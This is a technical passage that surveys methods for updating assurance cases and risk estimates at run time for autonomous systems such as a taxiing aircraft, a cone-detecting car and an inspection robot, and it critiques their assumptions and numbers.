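| With errors that small, the controller keeps the aircraft within 2 m | Formal proof | The aircraft responds to steering as modeled | Difference between predicted and actual motion |
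| If the aircraft nears the limit, the brakes stop it in time | Braking tests | The runway is dry | Stopping distances across the fleet |

Assurance measures come from the last column. To affect the argument, each measure needs a threshold at which its claim no longer holds, such as the 30% probability of exceeding 2 m that Asaadi and colleagues chose.

### During a mission and between missions

During a taxi operation, software can update the numbers in the assurance case and withdraw a claim when a number crosses its threshold. If the aircraft reaches standing water, for example, the software can treat the braking claim as unsupported and slow the aircraft. But to extend the argument to wet runways, engineers need new braking tests, someone has to judge whether the results are good enough, and the regulator who approved the old argument has to be able to follow the new one.

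Denney and Pai also distinguish assessing risk at run time, within a mission, from revising the risk estimate between missions, which can draw on data from a whole fleet.

Software can also complete an assurance case during a mission. In the method of Calinescu and colleagues, engineers write a partial case before deployment. Whenever the system changes its own settings, software verifies the new settings and adds the result to the case as evidence. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle that must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 m it travels, with its sensors using no more than 120 joules. If a sensor fails, the software looks for a new combination of speed and sensors that meets both requirements. If it finds none within two seconds, the vehicle stops. The method assumes that the requirements are correct, so a person still has to decide whether 20 measurements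 are enough.

### Revising risk from barrier failures

Denney and Pai connect the assurance case to a bow-tie diagram to find out how much a failed claim matters. The unwanted event is in the middle, with the threats that can cause it on the left and its consequences on the right. Barriers on the connecting lines either prevent the event or limit its consequences. A barrier's integrity is the probability that it works when needed.

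In the taxiing example, the event in the middle is the aircraft exceeding its allowed distance from the centerline. The threats are a controller malfunction and obscured runway markings, and the consequence is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. One barrier, perception failover, disengages the neural network when its position estimates can't be trusted. Emergency braking is the last barrier before the aircraft leaves the runway.

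Each barrier has a safety indicator, which consists of a metric, a threshold and a period or number of operations. For perception failover, the indicator allows at most two failures in ten taxi operations. Engineers also use these counts to revise the risk:

1. They estimate each barrier's integrity from tests before deployment. Perception failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, so its integrity starts as a Beta distribution with parameters 24 and 8, which has a mean of 75%.
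2. They add the successes and failures from operation to these parameters.
3. They put the new means into the risk model and recalculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the runway.

Suppose an airport wants to free its runway sooner, so the operator lets the network stay in control through larger deviations than the assurance case allows. Over the next ten taxi operations, perception failover fails four times by the assurance case's original standard. Denney and Pai insist on counting failures by that standard, because a relaxed definition of failure would hide the change.

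| Quantity | Before | After ten operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception failover works | 24 / 32 = 75% | 30 / 42 = 71.4% |
| Markings are obscured | 10 / 200 = 5% | 14 / 210 = 6.7% |
| Aircraft leaves the runway, per taxi operation | 1.60 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ |

The risk ratio, the new probability divided by the approved one, is 1.49. The risk is still in the broad "low" category, so the category alone would not show the increase.

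The operator then delays emergency braking too, and the integrity of emergency braking falls to 96%. The probability of leaving the runway rises to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴, or 15 times the approved value. The chance of completing 1,000 such taxi operations without an accident would still be 79%. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margins practical drift. Barrier failures are much more frequent than accidents, so they can reveal drift before anyone gets hurt.

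The numbers are illustrative, and ten operations are too few to establish much. The 95% credible interval for the integrity of perception failover runs from about 57% to 84%, which includes the original 75%. If the true integrity were still 75%, there would be a 47% chance of more than two failures in ten attempts, so the indicator would often raise a false alarm. Denney and Pai's prototype passes only the means through the risk model, but they plan to also include the uncertainty.

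The example also counts the same ten operations in two incompatible ways. The estimate for perception failover counts the six operations without a failure as successes, as if the barrier had been needed all ten times. The estimate for the markings counts the same six as operations with visible markings, when the barrier would not have been needed. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a risk ratio of about 2.1 if the markings were obscured all ten times and 1.7 if they were obscured four times. Operators therefore need to record how often a barrier was needed as well as how often it failed.

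The choice of prior also affects the estimated integrity. If perception failover had passed all 32 tests, the estimate would be 100%, and obscured markings would seem to pose no risk. A uniform prior would give 97% instead.

### Recalculating risk during a mission

In *ReSonAte* (2021), researchers at Vanderbilt University adapted the bow-tie diagram for use during a mission. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains that their tool uses lookup tables that give how often each threat occurs and how likely each barrier is to work in different states of the vehicle and its environment. A state can include sensor failures, weather and the output of a novelty detector. The researchers estimate these values beforehand from a calibration data set, so the vehicle only has to look up the values for the current state.

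The tool combines the values into a hazard rate λ, the expected number of hazardous events per unit of time. The probability of at least one such event within time *t* is then:

1 − e^(−λt)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that rain obscures the markings 0.1 times per minute. The barriers fail in 5% of these cases when the camera images look familiar, but in 20% when the novelty detector raises an alarm. The hazard rate is then 0.005 per minute without an alarm and 0.02 with one, so the probability of a hazardous event over five minutes of taxiing rises from 2.5% to 9.5%.

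This method responds at once to a change in conditions, whereas Denney and Pai's needs several operations to show an effect. But its stored values stay the same during the mission, so they are wrong if the brakes have worn since calibration. As with the situations in CUBICS, adding conditions leaves many states with little or no data. The two methods could complement each other if counts from the fleet were used to correct the tables between missions.

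### Safety performance indicators

For road vehicles, UL 4600, the standard on safety cases for autonomous products, similarly calls for safety performance indicators (SPIs). Each SPI is tied to a claim in the safety case and compares a measured value with a threshold. When the value crosses the threshold, the claim is false as stated, even if nobody has been hurt.

The standard distinguishes leading indicators, such as the number of low-confidence classifications, from lagging ones, such as the number of accidents. Leading indicators give early warning, but engineers have to show that they are related to harm. Lagging indicators measure harm directly, though the data take much longer to accumulate.

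In a purely qualitative argument, an SPI can only refute a claim or leave it unchanged. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, instead use SPIs to raise or lower a subjective opinion about a claim. Their example is a car that assists its driver in highway construction zones, where a neural network has to detect traffic cones. In tests before deployment, the network detected 2,334 cones and missed 106. With a prior weight of 2, the opinion is:

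- belief = 2,334 / 2,442 = 0.956
- disbelief = 106 / 2,442 = 0.043
- uncertainty = 2 / 2,442 = 0.001

The researchers then add some uncertainty because the test data may have flaws that the counts don't reveal.

During operation, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time. A frame violates the SPI if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After each group of ten frames, the software updates the claim in two steps:

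1. It adds the new successes and violations to the evidence for and against the claim, much as a Bayesian update would.
2. It moves part of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the SPI. Without violations, this step has no effect.

One violation in ten frames gives a disbelief in the SPI of 1/12, or 0.083. The table shows the result if the second step moves exactly that share of the belief. It leaves out the uncertainty that the researchers add at the start.

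| Stage | Belief from counts alone | Belief with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before operation | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| After ten frames with one violation | 0.956 | 0.876 |
| After 1,000 more frames without violations | 0.968 | 0.912 |
| After 4,400 more frames without violations | 0.984 | 0.956 |

One bad frame hardly changes the count, but it takes 4,400 good frames to undo the penalty. Recovery would be faster if there were more uncertainty at the start.

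Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA. In one run, the network misjudged several cones, probably because some of them hid others. Belief in the claim dropped, then slowly recovered, but ended lower than it started. In a run without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short run at night left considerable uncertainty because it provided little evidence. These results show that the rule behaves as intended, but the researchers didn't compare belief with the network's detection rate in later runs, so it's unclear whether the resulting numbers are right.

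### The price of leaving Bayes' rule

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues depart from Bayes' rule because they consider a fast response to violations more important than an exact probability. The drawback is that, as evidence accumulates over a long period, each group of good frames adds less and less belief, while each isolated violation still removes a twelfth of it.

Suppose one frame in 1,000 violates the SPI. Under the assumptions in the table, belief would average only about 0.10 after 120,000 frames, whereas counting alone would give 0.998. The uncertainty would also be close to zero by then, so the low belief would look well supported. An engineer could no longer compare the belief value with a required success rate.

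A separate alarm could provide the fast response without this side effect. The software could slow the car after a violation and still estimate the violation rate from ordinary counts. If old evidence makes the estimate change too slowly, engineers can gradually give that evidence less weight. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest such discounting for indicators with no recent data.

The definition of the SPI causes other problems. A frame without cones counts as a success, so belief in the cone detector rises while the car drives along an empty road. A frame in which the network misses two of five cones also counts as a success, although a detection rate of 60% is far below the 95.66% in the original claim. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes independent groups of frames, but successive frames are similar.

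The simulator shows how many cones the network missed, but on a real road the monitor would need another source for that number.

### The dispute over numerical confidence

The cone detector's claim is about something engineers can count. Some methods also try to calculate confidence in an entire argument. People assign numbers to the lowest-level claims or evidence, and an algorithm combines those numbers into one for the main claim.

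Researchers disagree about whether such numbers mean anything. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports that Graydon and Holloway had little success reproducing published examples of these methods, and that some methods gave implausible results. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

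How an argument is divided into claims can also affect the result. Suppose a method multiplies the confidence in five supporting claims. If reviewers give each one 95%, the main claim gets 77%. If the author splits each supporting claim in two and reviewers give every part 95%, the main claim gets 60%, although nothing about the aircraft has changed. Reviewers could avoid this by giving the smaller claims higher values, but few people can reliably tell 95% from 97.5% for a claim such as "the training data are suitable".

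Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods and one had a positive opinion. Only two had used such a method on a real system, so most of the criticism came from people without that experience. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so these proportions are weak evidence about the whole profession.

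Some participants said that engineers can't reliably turn their judgment into the numbers a method needs, or that a regulator would ask where a figure such as 86% came from. Others warned that people might trust a number because it looks scientific. The amount of work is another obstacle. One method needs four numbers for each lowest-level item and three for each item above, so an argument with 500 items would need between 1,500 and 2,000 numbers. The participant with a positive opinion had found that experts give better judgments when they can react to an initial estimate.

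All 19 participants used reviews, and 12 looked for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. One participant's organization first looked for defeaters after it had already produced several safety cases for its product. It found about 25 new problems that a confidence score would not have identified, and roughly half of them were hard to fix.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) raises a related objection, that proofs, statistics, simulation results and field records "should not be collapsed into a single confidence score" because they differ in strength and depend on different assumptions. Suppose the taxiing argument combines a proof, image tests and a year of field records into a score of 98%. If the runway markings are repainted in a new color, the image tests may no longer apply but the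 proof still does, and the score doesn't show which part of the argument needs attention.

An assurance measure should come from a model of the system, and engineers should test it against data. Denney and Pai say they want to base the quantification of assurance on safety measurement. When a model forecasts a 95% probability that the aircraft will stay within 2 m, engineers can observe whether it does, so they can check whether such forecasts are calibrated. They can't test 95% confidence in an entire argument this way, because there is only one argument and nobody may ever learn whether its main claim was true.

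This reply also allows some combinations of evidence. The confidence composition of Ruchkin and colleagues combines a proof and several monitor outputs into one probability, but it is the probability of a defined event, so engineers can compare it with what happens in test runs. Software needs a number like this to decide when to brake.

Many important claims cannot be measured, however. For example, the claim that the engineers have identified all the hazards has no observed frequency, and a bow-tie diagram contains no probability for a threat that nobody included. Reviews and defeaters are more useful than a number for these claims.

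### How much tools can automate

Software can already handle much of the bookkeeping. Denney and Pai's tool, AdvoCATE, imports data from simulations or sensors, calculates the indicators and links each one to the relevant claim or barrier. A table shows in green or red whether each indicator meets its threshold. Denney and Pai also outline a consistency rule that requires every measurable part of the argument to have an indicator and the argument to include the reason each indicator matters. The rule doesn't yet cover changes to the safety design, such as replacing a barrier.

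In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) automate the link between formal verification and the assurance argument. Their example is a robot that inspects a nuclear storage facility. It slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops at a critical level. Engineers write the required properties in a file for PRISM, a tool that calculates probabilities in a model of the robot. Whenever they save the file, a plugin reruns PRISM and generates a new GSN argument with one claim for each property.

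Engineers still have to manually link the results of a second verification tool and mark the claims that need run-time data. Under the full plan, software would reopen a claim when confidence in it fell below a threshold such as 95%, and engineers would then decide which evidence to renew first based on cost and importance. Abeywickrama and colleagues leave the run-time part, the handling of later system changes and the extension to learned components to future work.

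Automatic updates keep the argument consistent with the formula, but they do not correct a formula that fails to express the intended claim. One property in the robot example is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the slower mode. Its formula requires only that the robot is in that mode at some moment when radiation is at the warning level. The robot could therefore ignore one warning, respond to a later one and still satisfy the formula.

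*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) links the assurance argument to current operating conditions. Its example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians. Engineers identify the hazards, trace their causes with fault trees and convert the trees into a Bayesian network. They then add information about the training data, the detector's uncertainty and its tests. While the car drives, software enters the weather, road type and speed into the network, which calculates a confidence score for the evidence behind each claim.

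Experts supply the initial probabilities, which engineers can later refine with simulation data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the score being calculated in CARLA as the weather changed. They don't report whether the object detector failed more often when the score was low, so the demonstration doesn't establish that the score is a good guide to safety.

In one example, software learns the limits of the operational design domain from simulated drives. One learned rule, for fast driving in heavy rain, allows the car to operate when visibility is 2,615 m or less but not when visibility is better, which is the opposite of what one would expect. The rule may reflect a quirk of the simulated drives, and an engineer would have to find and correct it before the car used it to decide whether to keep driving.
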